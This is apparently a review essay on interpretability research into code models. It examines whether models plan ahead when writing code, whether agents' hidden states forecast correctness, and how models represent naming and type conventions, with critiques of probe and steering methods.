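They ran this search on 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python exercises with tests. They classed the model as planning (looking ahead) on 13 problems and as improvising on 11. The other 36 fit neither class or could not be decided. The model sometimes switched between lookahead and improvisation from one token to the next, and they found no clear rule for when it did each.

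### Three cases

In the first case, the task is to sort a list of school subjects by mark. Each item is a pair such as `('Maths', 97)`, and the model wrote:

```python
return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

Python counts from 0, so `x[1]` is the second value in each pair. The model was about to write the comma after `marks` when Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature that favoured "1". The model closed the bracket instead, leaving `return sorted(marks)`, which sorts the subjects alphabetically and fails the tests. They conclude that the model writes the comma because it is going to write the "1". Even if that is right, the model had already written `sorted` by then, so it was filling in a detail of its approach.

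The second task is to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. After handling the smallest cases, the model wrote a correct formula:

```python
return (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6
```

When the researchers suppressed a feature that favoured "2", the function called itself instead:

```python
return tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1
```

This gives 5 for the fifth tetrahedral number, which should be 35. The switch from a formula to recursion looks like a change of method. The researchers traced it to a layer 0 feature at the word "find" in the instructions, more than 160 tokens before the formula.

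That distance is a reason to doubt the interpretation. A hidden state depends only on the text so far, which at that point was a standard opening ending in "Write a function to find", before the words "nth tetrahedral number". The hidden state at "find" would have been identical if the task had been to find a prime number, so it can't contain a choice of formula for tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing the feature clearly disrupted something the model used later, but not a method it had already chosen.

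The target is also somewhat uncertain, because Nainani and colleagues give it as "2" in their main text but as "1" in the appendix that records the exact settings. If the appendix is right, the case fails their test, because the recursive line contains "1" twice.

The third task is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, so `[1, 2, 3]` gives 321. The model's solution begins with `digits.sort()`, which arranges the digits from smallest to largest. A loop then joins them from last to first.

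At the indentation before the first line, a feature in layer 17 favoured "sort". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different program, which sets `max_num = 0` and then replaces that value whenever it finds a larger digit. The program returns the largest digit, which is 3 in the example. That is the wrong answer to the task, but searching for a maximum is a textbook programming plan.

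Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a choice between programming plans. The feature's target is the name of an operation, whereas "1" and "2" could appear in almost any program. The feature is active about two thirds of the way through the layers, when the model has read the whole task but has not yet written any working code. Most importantly, the lines containing the starting value, the comparison and the update all changed to fit the new plan, as one would expect if the feature helped select the whole approach.

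Even here the lookahead is short, because "sort" is only the third token of the first line, after `digits` and a full stop. The feature might represent only the call `digits.sort()`. Once a program begins with `max_num = 0`, a search for the maximum is a likely continuation, even if the model didn't select it beforehand. The researchers could check this by suppressing the feature, manually restoring `digits` as the first token, and letting the model continue. If it still sorted the digits, the suppression would only have changed the first token. They could also check whether the feature is active before a sorting routine that never uses the word "sort".

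### Problems with the test

The method can only detect lookahead for single tokens, and many plans have no token of their own. Code that computes a running total, for example, uses a loop, a zero, an equals sign and a plus sign, which all occur in programs of every kind. The rule about copying excludes other cases. A request to sort some numbers would put "sort" in the prompt, so the method couldn't distinguish planning the word from copying it.

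Some of the features are also hard to interpret. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria even though only one of their top ten tokens appeared later in the program. The other nine seemed unrelated to the task. In the sorting case, the earliest feature for "1" was in layer 0, at the word `sorted`. The task came before that word, but a hidden state in the first layer reflects little besides its own token, so the feature may have responded to `sorted` and happened to favour "1".

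The second criterion is easier to meet than it looks. Closing the bracket after `marks` ends the statement, so the later tokens change and the "1" disappears. Suppressing any feature that helped to produce the comma would therefore also remove the "1", whatever else the feature represented.

Steering can also damage the output. In another attempt on the tetrahedral task, suppressing features for an opening bracket produced a stream of "the" and "The". Nainani and colleagues excluded such cases, but milder damage could leave valid code that is simpler and wrong, like all three programs above. They also tried a range of steering strengths for each cluster, so each cluster had several chances to pass.

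Nainani and colleagues do not report a control in which they suppressed random features just as strongly. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) included this control in a similar experiment on English grammar. They had Qwen3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The article depends on the noun much as the comma after `marks` depends on the sorting key.

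In the largest model analysed this way, with 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" were already active when the model wrote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Zeroing random active features occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help. Random interference can therefore break a correct answer but seems unlikely to repair a wrong one, and the three main cases from Gemma-2-2B are all broken programs.

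Hanna and Ameisen also ruled out the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features favour the token "an" directly. When they repeated the intervention with all the model's other features frozen, the effect was much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore seem to work partly through other features that specialise in articles. A similar check on the comma would show whether the feature for "1" works through any feature that represents sorting by a key.

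### The effect of instruction tuning

Nainani and colleagues gave the same problems to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had not been instruction-tuned. It solved all 11 of the problems on which the tuned model improvised but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model showed lookahead. If both groups were equally hard for the base model, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the groups may well differ in difficulty, since programs in which an early token depends on a later one may simply be harder. Soloway's group couldn't separate plans from difficulty in their 1983 experiment either.

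The base model's mistakes are more informative than its score. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct target, "2", but also for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. This is better evidence than the three main cases because the intervention repaired a program instead of breaking one. On the digits task, the base model's features favoured "max", and it never sorted the digits. Suppressing the relevant features in the tuned model produced the same wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines lookahead that the base model already has, perhaps by helping to select the right target.

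Research on other tasks partly supports the idea that models plan ahead. Maar and colleagues studied rhyme in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them in both base and tuned versions. To change the rhyme, they steered each model with the average difference between its hidden states at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another. One model normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Tuned models generally rhymed more reliably than base models, and steering had a larger effect on their predictions for the words before the rhyme.

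Hanna and Ameisen found that base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better than instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an" over "a". The tuned versions were much better at a simple subtraction task in which the model has to write "is" instead of "are" because only one animal is left. They attribute the difference to the training data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning of these models emphasised mathematics. If so, tuning on code could strengthen lookahead for code without strengthening it in general.

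### How far ahead models look

The distance seems to depend on what the task requires. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on several tasks and measured how much the hidden states for a prompt had in common with those for each token the model wrote afterwards. Because hidden states contain too many numbers to compare directly, they trained a network to replace each group of states with one of a limited set of codes. They then computed the mutual information between the codes $A$ for the prompt and the codes $B$ for a later token:

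$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is how often codes $a$ and $b$ occur together. If each side has two equally common codes and they always match, knowing one reveals the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). If the codes on the two sides are independent, the mutual information is 0.

In one task, the model continued sentences in an artificial grammar, where most constraints are local. Mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In another task, the model read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Information about later points stayed comparatively high in this task. On paths with two intermediate points, the prompt's hidden states held more information about the second than about the first, perhaps because the model worked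 backwards from the goal.

Each of these puzzles had two correct paths and one decoy. When a model wrote one correct path, its hidden states for the prompt also contained information about the other. With ordinary training, the hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had features for both "2" and a minus sign, may similarly have represented an option it did not write. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states. The prompt determines both correct paths, so the states could contain information about the second path without the model using it.

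Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for lookahead over whole paragraphs of ordinary text. They took the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to recover the next paragraph from them. In one method, they copied the states into a run with an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to a vector that a separate model could turn into text. They compared the results with the real next paragraph by cosine similarity:

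| What the text came from | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Copied hidden states | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| The trained linear map | 0.55 |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break were therefore about as informative as a glimpse of the next five tokens, but much less informative about the rest of the document. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of everything the model would write, the recovered outlines were usually related to the right subject, but only 24% shared even basic details with the real one.

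The information also appears late. In Gemma-2-9B, texts that the researchers recovered from tokens before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 for texts recovered at the break. Although the researchers had already set both topics, the model seems to have begun working on the second only when it reached the break. A model might handle the functions in a program similarly, but Pochinkov and colleagues caution that their method does not transfer directly to code. They also do not establish how much the model's output depends on the information they recovered.

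### Readable and used lookahead

Hanna and Ameisen had models add a sentence introducing a new animal to a story. In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 among the four most common animals. But when they replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with states from a run that had led to a different animal, that animal appeared in less than 10% of cases in every model they tested.

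In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) made the same comparison for rhyme in three families of open models. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. These probes did much better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The difference was particularly large in the larger models.

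They then tested whether the models used this information. They ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied hidden states from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the states in all layers at one token. Each figure is based on 100 samples but only five pairs of lines.

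| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In that model, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the break, while random sets of heads had no effect. The other models used the last word directly as they wrote, although a probe could detect the rhyme at the break. As controls, Ma and Rui replaced the last word's state with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather, and the new rhyme almost never appeared. They name code completion as a task for future work.

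Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. They conclude that lookahead is universal in models with a billion parameters or more. Nainani and colleagues, by contrast, found no lookahead when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The results may not conflict, because a model could prepare for a sound without settling on a word. Nainani and colleagues tested one poem and looked for features for a particular word, while Maar and colleagues steered towards a family of rhymes and averaged over many poems.

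It is less clear how much the early information shapes the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. It chose one with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rhyme had influenced the earlier words in the line. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme and found that the words the models wrote before it made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. In their analysis, features that mark the approaching end of the line cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from earlier in the text, so it writes most of the line without planning for the rhyme.

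A likely reason for this pattern is that a model can attend to its whole prompt at every step. It doesn't have to choose a rhyme or topic in advance if it can retrieve the relevant words when it needs them. In code, too, the task description stays available until the last line. Lookahead is useful mainly where an early token depends on a later one, as "an" depends on "accountant" and the first step of a path depends on the goal. The results for Gemma-2-2B fit this explanation, since the most believable cases of lookahead involve a comma a few tokens before a sorting key and the word `digits` just before `.sort()`.

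Larger models may look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that lookahead increased with size up to 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B used the line break while smaller Gemma models did not, but the even larger Llama model did not use it either. Gemma-2-2B is much smaller than the models that now write most code, so its short lookahead is weak evidence about them. A starting value such as `total = 0` would be a better test than a comma, because it depends on an update that may be several lines away, but none of these studies reports an intervention on a starting value.

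## What do coding agents represent about code they have not yet written?

A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets the model work on a codebase. At each step the model writes some reasoning and a command, the software runs the command, and the model reads the result. To fix a bug, an agent might search for a function, open two files, edit a line, run the tests, read the failures and edit again. An attempt can take many more steps than this. *SWE-Residual* (2026) is a benchmark built from agents' failed attempts at programming tasks. On one of its two sets of tasks, the median attempt took 134 steps, and the median result changed nine files.

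Lookahead is harder for an agent than for a model writing a single function. The single-function model has the whole program in its context, and the clearest cases of lookahead so far span only a few tokens. An agent has read only parts of the codebase, which changes with every edit, and dozens of steps may separate a decision from the edit that carries it out. Much of the text in between is file contents and test results that the agent can't predict. The agent can also write down its intentions and read them later, so it has less need to keep them in its hidden states.

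Most of the research that bears on this question asks whether code is correct, and not what it contains. It began with single functions.

### Probes for correct functions

In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) had five code models write ten solutions to each of several hundred short problems, and used tests to label each solution right or wrong. They trained a small neural network to predict the label from the last layer's hidden state at the last token. On new problems from the same benchmark, this probe was right 73% to 79% of the time, compared with 66% to 70% for a classifier that read the finished code through CodeT5+, a separate small model.

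The probe did worse on a different benchmark, with 56% to 69% accuracy. For two of the five models, calling every solution correct would have been more accurate. On functions inside real projects, its accuracy was 75% to 86%, but 75% to 88% of that code was wrong, so always answering "wrong" would have done about as well.

The best layer and token for such a probe vary between models. Vu, Bui and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns which ones to use (*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, 2025). On short problems from a new benchmark, it judged whether the code was correct with 63% to 71% accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini, which saw only the problem and the finished code, was 91% to 97% accurate. A strong model could therefore learn much more about correctness from the code than the probe could from the hidden states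 of the model that wrote it.

A probe can also predict whether code is correct by detecting only how hard the problem is. If a model solves one problem nine times out of ten and another only once in ten, knowing which problem is harder is enough to predict most of the results. Choosing among several solutions to the same problem is a fairer test, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. When Bui and colleagues used their probe to choose solutions, the share of problems solved rose by one to six percentage points.

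In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) subtracted the hidden state for a wrong program from the hidden state for a correct program for the same task, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They then used this direction to pick the correct program out of four. On practical tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench, this succeeded 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Asking the models how confident they were in each program succeeded at most 41% of the time, and picking the program to which the model assigned the highest probability succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time.

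That last result is far below chance, meaning the model almost always assigned the correct program a lower probability than the others. The correct programs were the benchmark's reference solutions, while language models wrote the wrong ones, so the programs probably differ in style as well as correctness, and the direction may partly detect who wrote the code. Ribeiro and colleagues also ranked programs that all came from the same model, which avoids this problem. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, their best version raised the success rate by an average of 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest existing method. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about whether a particular program is correct.

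### Predicting success before writing

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the model's single attempt at each of 444 competition problems would pass, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.657, but the probe still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states.

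This may not be lookahead. The hidden state at the end of a prompt is the same on every attempt, so it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. It can reflect only how likely the model is to solve a problem like this one, and the model could estimate that without having any particular program in mind.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* also used hidden states from the end of the prompt, but then changed them. It looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that predict success or failure on short Python exercises. Its best feature for predicting failure had an F1 score of 0.821. The feature was active for 98.5% of the problems the model got wrong, but the model got 30% of the problems it was active for right. About 70% of the programs appear to have been wrong, in which case predicting failure every time would also score about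 0.82. The AUC, which doesn't reward predicting failure every time, was only about 0.6.

Steering with a different feature, one more often active before correct programs, repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. One of the repairs resembles a change of programming plan. The task was to count how often each character appears in a string, and the model had originally written:

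```python
return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)
```

This gives every character a count of zero. After steering, the model wrote a standard counting loop that adds 1 whenever a character appears again. But the feature mainly favours spaces, tabs and comments, so it may have helped simply by making the model spread its answer over several lines.

Editing the model's weights to stop it writing this direction to its residual stream broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. But the edited model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the direction seems necessary for writing code. This doesn't establish that the direction represents correctness.

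### Probing an agent during its work

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) extended correctness probes to agents. The study tested two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 500 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, which uses Python projects, and 731 from SWE-Bench-Pro, which also includes other languages. Each model made up to ten attempts at each task, of at most 100 steps each. This produced 22,714 trajectories (complete records of an agent's run). The median trajectory had 52 steps but only two edits.

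After every edit, they saved the codebase and checked whether it:

- parsed or compiled
- passed all the benchmark's tests for the task
- failed fewer tests than at the start
- broke any test that had passed at the start

They recorded hidden states at every fifth token the model wrote, in five of its 40 layers. Each state received the labels of the most recent edit, or of the original code if the agent had not yet edited anything. They then trained a linear probe for each property and layer, and tested it on tasks it had not seen. The table shows the AUC at the best layer:

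| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks working tests | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

For the three properties that involve tests, the probes did worst at layer 1, best at layer 21 or 31, and somewhat worse at the last layer. For example, the AUC for whether Qwen's code passed all tests on SWE-Bench-Verified was 0.65 at layer 1, 0.81 at layer 11, 0.82 at layer 21, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40.

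Parsing followed a different pattern, with the probe for Laguna already scoring 0.76 at layer 1 on SWE-Bench-Pro, close to its best. The probe may have been detecting the programming language, because over 92% of the labels on the Python benchmark were positive, compared with 52% to 57% on the mixed-language one. When Silva and colleagues trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other, the parsing probes fell to near chance. The probes for passing all tests still scored 0.65 to 0.78, 0.04 to 0.09 lower than probes trained and tested on the same benchmark.

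As a control, Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and these probes scored 0.50 to 0.51. Silva and colleagues conclude that agents maintain a representation of the program and update it as they work.

The shuffling control rules out some mistakes in the procedure, but not simpler explanations for the scores. Shuffling removes every connection between hidden states and labels, including any that arises because an agent is near the end of its run or has just read a test report. A classifier trained on the agent's transcript would be a better comparison, since an agent that has just seen its tests pass has probably written code that also passes the benchmark's tests.

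A probe can also easily score well on these labels by detecting how far the agent has got. Until the first edit, the code always fails the task's tests, because it is still the original code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the recorded states come before the first edit and that the code passes in 40% of the rest. A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would then have an AUC of 0.81, without any information about whether the edits were right.

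### Forecasts up to 50 steps ahead

To test for lookahead, Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each distance from 0 to 50 steps. A probe for distance 10 reads the hidden state at step 15, for example, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests at step 25. They excluded the last 50 steps of each trajectory so that every probe used the same hidden states, which also removed all the shorter trajectories. For Laguna and the property of passing all tests, the best layers scored approximately as follows:

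| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The scores fell steeply over about the first 25 steps and then levelled off slightly above chance. Silva and colleagues estimate that such forecasts work up to roughly 25 steps ahead, a distance they call the agent's "latent programming horizon". They interpret it as evidence that agents anticipate the programs they will write.

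However, a forecast can be right without anticipating any new code. Suppose an agent edits at steps 20 and 40. At step 25, a probe that predicts 10 steps ahead has to give the label for step 35, which is still the label of the edit at step 20. A probe that detects only the current state of the code will be right. This must happen often, since the median trajectory has two edits. It would also make the scores fall with distance, because longer forecasts reach past the next edit more often.

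Jin and Rinard checked for this in their robot experiment by comparing their probe with a baseline that predicted no change, and the probe did only slightly better. Silva and colleagues report no such baseline. They could also have separately scored the forecasts that extend past a new edit, since only these concern code the agent has not yet written.

Task difficulty could explain some of what remains. Silva and colleagues kept each task's trajectories on one side of the train-test split, so the probes couldn't memorise which tasks were hard. But the probes could still learn general signs of difficulty, which Di Cicco's result suggests are easy to read from a prompt. Such signs would help the probes predict even 50 steps ahead and would transfer between benchmarks.

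*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much task difficulty alone can raise a failure predictor's AUC. In one example, an agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor given only these two success rates has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But within each task its AUC is 0.50, because it gives every attempt at that task the same score.

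They then trained new probes on Silva and colleagues' trajectories from SWE-Bench-Verified. The probes read hidden states after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and predicted whether the attempt would eventually succeed. Among attempts at the same task, the average AUC was near chance, at 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Across all tasks, a baseline that used only the length of the text and the number of turns so far beat the best probe for Laguna, but it was also near chance within tasks.

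The Laguna experiment tested the 25-step forecasts only indirectly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final result from an agent's opening turns, whereas Silva and colleagues also used later turns and predicted the state of the code a set number of steps ahead. The experiment could also have missed a weak effect, such as an AUC of 0.53. Visible features of complete trajectories, such as their length and the errors they contain, reached 0.656 within tasks, so more information about a particular attempt does become available as it proceeds. Still, the Laguna result makes it risky to attribute a score of 0.55, or even 0.65, to anticipation when the comparison includes different tasks. Silva and colleagues could repeat their forecasts within tasks, because their data contain up to ten attempts per task.

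### An expected design or an expected success?

Even a forecast that passed these checks would concern only whether later code works. Two programs that pass the same tests get the same label even if their plans differ, so the probes can't show which program an agent will write. Silva and colleagues also made no interventions. They acknowledge that their probes don't show whether agents use the information, and they leave steering to future work.

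To look for an anticipated design, a researcher could use tasks with more than one good solution. Suppose an agent has to make a server report its average response time. It could keep a running total and a counter and update both after each request, or it could store every response time in a list and compute the average when someone asks for it. Either design can work, and either can contain a bug:

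| Code the agent later writes | Tests | Expected success | Expected design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total and counter | pass | high | running total |
| List of times | pass | high | list |
| Running total and counter, with a bug | fail | low | running total |
| List of times, with a bug | fail | low | list |

The researcher would collect several attempts at many such tasks and train a probe to predict the design from hidden states recorded before the agent makes its first edit or names its choice in its written reasoning. The test would use new tasks, compare attempts at the same task and include only attempts that later succeed, so that the probe could not rely on task difficulty or expected success. A classifier given the same transcript would show how well less obvious clues in the text already predict the choice.

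The researcher could also test when the agent settles on a design by resuming a run 20 times from the same step, with different random choices of tokens each time. If 19 of the continuations used a running total, the text so far would have largely determined the design. If they split evenly, no probe could predict the design from that step better than chance, because every continuation starts from the same hidden states.

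In the last stage, the researcher would intervene at a step where the agent usually goes on to write a running total. They would add the direction for the list design and let the agent continue reading files and running tests. If the direction represents a design, the agent's edit several steps later should create a list, add each response time to it and compute the average from it, and the code should still pass its tests. Changing an estimate of success might affect how carefully the agent tests its work, but would give it no particular reason to switch between two working designs.

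## Do models represent coding conventions?

Two programmers who choose the same design can still write very different code, and Soloway and Ehrlich's rules of discourse cover some of these differences. Teams also have house styles, which specify details such as where braces go and how to capitalise names. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) defines coding conventions as constraints beyond those of a language's grammar, referring mainly to house styles.

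### Why training should teach conventions

A language model trains by predicting the next token, so it benefits from learning conventions, which make code more predictable. If nearly every programmer starts a counter at zero, a model that has learned this convention will predict the `0` after `count =` more accurately.

The idea goes back to *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012). They argued that people could write endlessly varied sentences and programs, but most of what they write is simple and repetitive. They took basic statistical models made for English, which predict a word from the few words before it, and found that they worked even better on code.

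In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) introduced Naturalize, a system that learned a codebase's conventions from the code itself and suggested names and formatting that would fit in better. They also found that a third of reviews of code changes contained feedback about conventions, so programmers often break them and their colleagues care. They thought this happens partly because a convention emerges from many small choices spread over a codebase, and no individual programmer sees them all. A model can be trained on all of those choices.

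However, such a model learns what programmers do, which isn't always what they think they should do. If most programmers needlessly set a variable to zero before reading its value from the user, the model will learn to predict the unnecessary line.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of code. It starts from the surprisal of each token, which is higher when the model gave the token a lower probability:

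$$s_i = -\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token and $t_{<i}$ is everything before it. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal of the $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}$$

The two averaging programs from Soloway's experiments start their counters differently. With invented probabilities, the calculation for the two lines looks like this:

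| Line | Probability of each token | Surprisal in bits | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count = 0` | 1/4, 1, 1/2 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `count = -1` | 1/4, 1, 1/32, 1/2 | 2, 0, 5, 1 | 2 | 4 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The minus sign causes all of the difference. But if the line belonged to a program of about 100 tokens with an average surprisal of 1 bit, the change would raise the whole program's perplexity only from 2 to about 2.06.

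In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) measured surprisal separately for different parts of a program, such as names and assigned values. In one example, they kept the code before a variable's declaration fixed and changed only the variable's name. For a small Qwen2.5-Coder model, surprisal was lowest for names that fitted the context, and progressively higher for vague, misleading and obfuscated names.

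Wang and Barr also built a formula that predicts how readable people will find a program. It combines five measures of surprisal with six others, such as the length of the longest line. Across 1,100 programs and snippets that people had rated, its average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.63, about 0.09 higher than the best earlier method's. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from surprisal, and they chose the measures using the same ratings, so the correlation may be slightly overstated. *Do People Prefer “Natural” code?* (2019) gives older but more direct evidence. In its human-subject study, people's preferences agreed with a language model's scores.

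### What low probability leaves open

A model might assign a low probability to code that breaks a convention. Its hidden states might also contain a signal that marks the code as a violation, and the model might use that signal when it reviews or writes code.

A model that assigns low probability to unconventional code does not necessarily represent it as unconventional, because code can be improbable for other reasons, such as a rare library or an unusual but sensible constant. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, by Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, treats improbable code as a possible sign of a bug, but a bug is not the same as a breach of convention.

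A model reads code in order, so when it reaches `count = -1`, it has not yet seen the loop that makes the −1 necessary. At that point, the minus sign is surprising only because counters rarely start at −1, and it would be just as surprising in a program that had a good reason for it. The model could recognise that the −1 serves two purposes only after reading the loop, so researchers should look for a signal there.

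A model could also use such a signal to predict more bad names, which would look like ignoring the signal. A programmer who has chosen one bad name will probably choose another, so a model that predicts the next token well should assign bad names a higher probability after the first. The same signal could lead the model to criticise the code when a user asks for a review and imitate it when a user asks for the next line.

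### Names as evidence for types

The most thorough intervention study on names concerns types. Python and TypeScript let programmers state a variable's type but don't require it. A model that fills in a missing type has two kinds of evidence, the variable's name and what the program does with it:

```python
def is_palindrome(s: ???):
    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The call to `lower` makes it fairly clear that `s` is text. But a model could also have learned that variables named `s` usually hold text, just as variables named `n` usually hold whole numbers.

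Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took real GitHub programs for which a model predicted the right type, then applied random semantics-preserving edits until the prediction was wrong. Each edit renamed a function's argument, renamed a type or deleted one of the program's other type annotations. In one Python program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` throughout was enough to change the model's prediction from the correct `dict` to `Repository`, a made-up type.

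This gave them hundreds of pairs of programs for each model, and the two programs in a pair had the same structure and the same correct answer. For each pair, they took the hidden states at the last token before the missing type and subtracted the edited program's state from the original's. They averaged these differences at each layer to get a steering direction for that layer. They then added the directions at five neighbouring layers while the model read edited programs that they hadn't used to calculate the directions. Each test set contained 100 programs that the model got wrong without steering, and no type was the correct answer for more than four of them.

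On TypeScript programs with every kind of edit, steering in the later middle layers restored the right type in 50% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. When the edits only renamed types, it did so in up to 80%. The exact figures below are for Python and come from the study's first version, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), which tested only the two StarCoderBase models. Each figure is the percentage of wrong predictions that steering corrected, using either the calculated direction or a random one.

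| Edit | 1B, steered | 1B, random | 7B, steered | 7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90 | 10 | 84 | 7 |
| Annotations removed | 48 | 20 | 49 | 11 |
| Variables renamed | 24 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| All edits | 36 | 16 | 50 | 10 |

The random directions are an important control because any disturbance will sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. Lucchetti and Guha also tried prompting the models with two solved examples of edited programs, which almost always helped less than steering. Additional training on renamed types made the smaller model only about as accurate as steering did.

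Directions from one language partly worked in the other. For renamed types in the 1B model, a direction from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python errors, compared with 90% for a direction from Python. With all edits combined, the TypeScript direction corrected 27% of the Python errors and the Python direction corrected 36%. For TypeScript errors, the Python direction corrected 34% and the TypeScript direction corrected 51%. So the models probably use some of the same mechanisms for types in both languages, but directions from the other language were "nearly as effective" for only some of the edits.

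Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that odd-looking code can fail to activate it. Their experiment strongly supports this, because they added the same direction to every program even though the right answer was `str` in one and `dict` in another. The direction therefore can't have supplied the answer. The model must have worked it out from the program, so the evidence was still available after the edits.

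The conclusion is weakest for variable names, which matter most for the rule that names should reflect function. When variables were renamed, steering corrected only 7 to 9 percentage points more Python errors than a random direction did. This may be partly because many wrong predictions were valid but vague, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`. Across models, languages and edits, steering worked less well where more of the wrong predictions were valid types (correlation −0.69). If renaming a variable often makes a model predict a vaguer type, the name was supplying detail that the rest of the program leaves open. For example, a variable called `config` probably holds a `Config`, even if the function only treats it as a dictionary.

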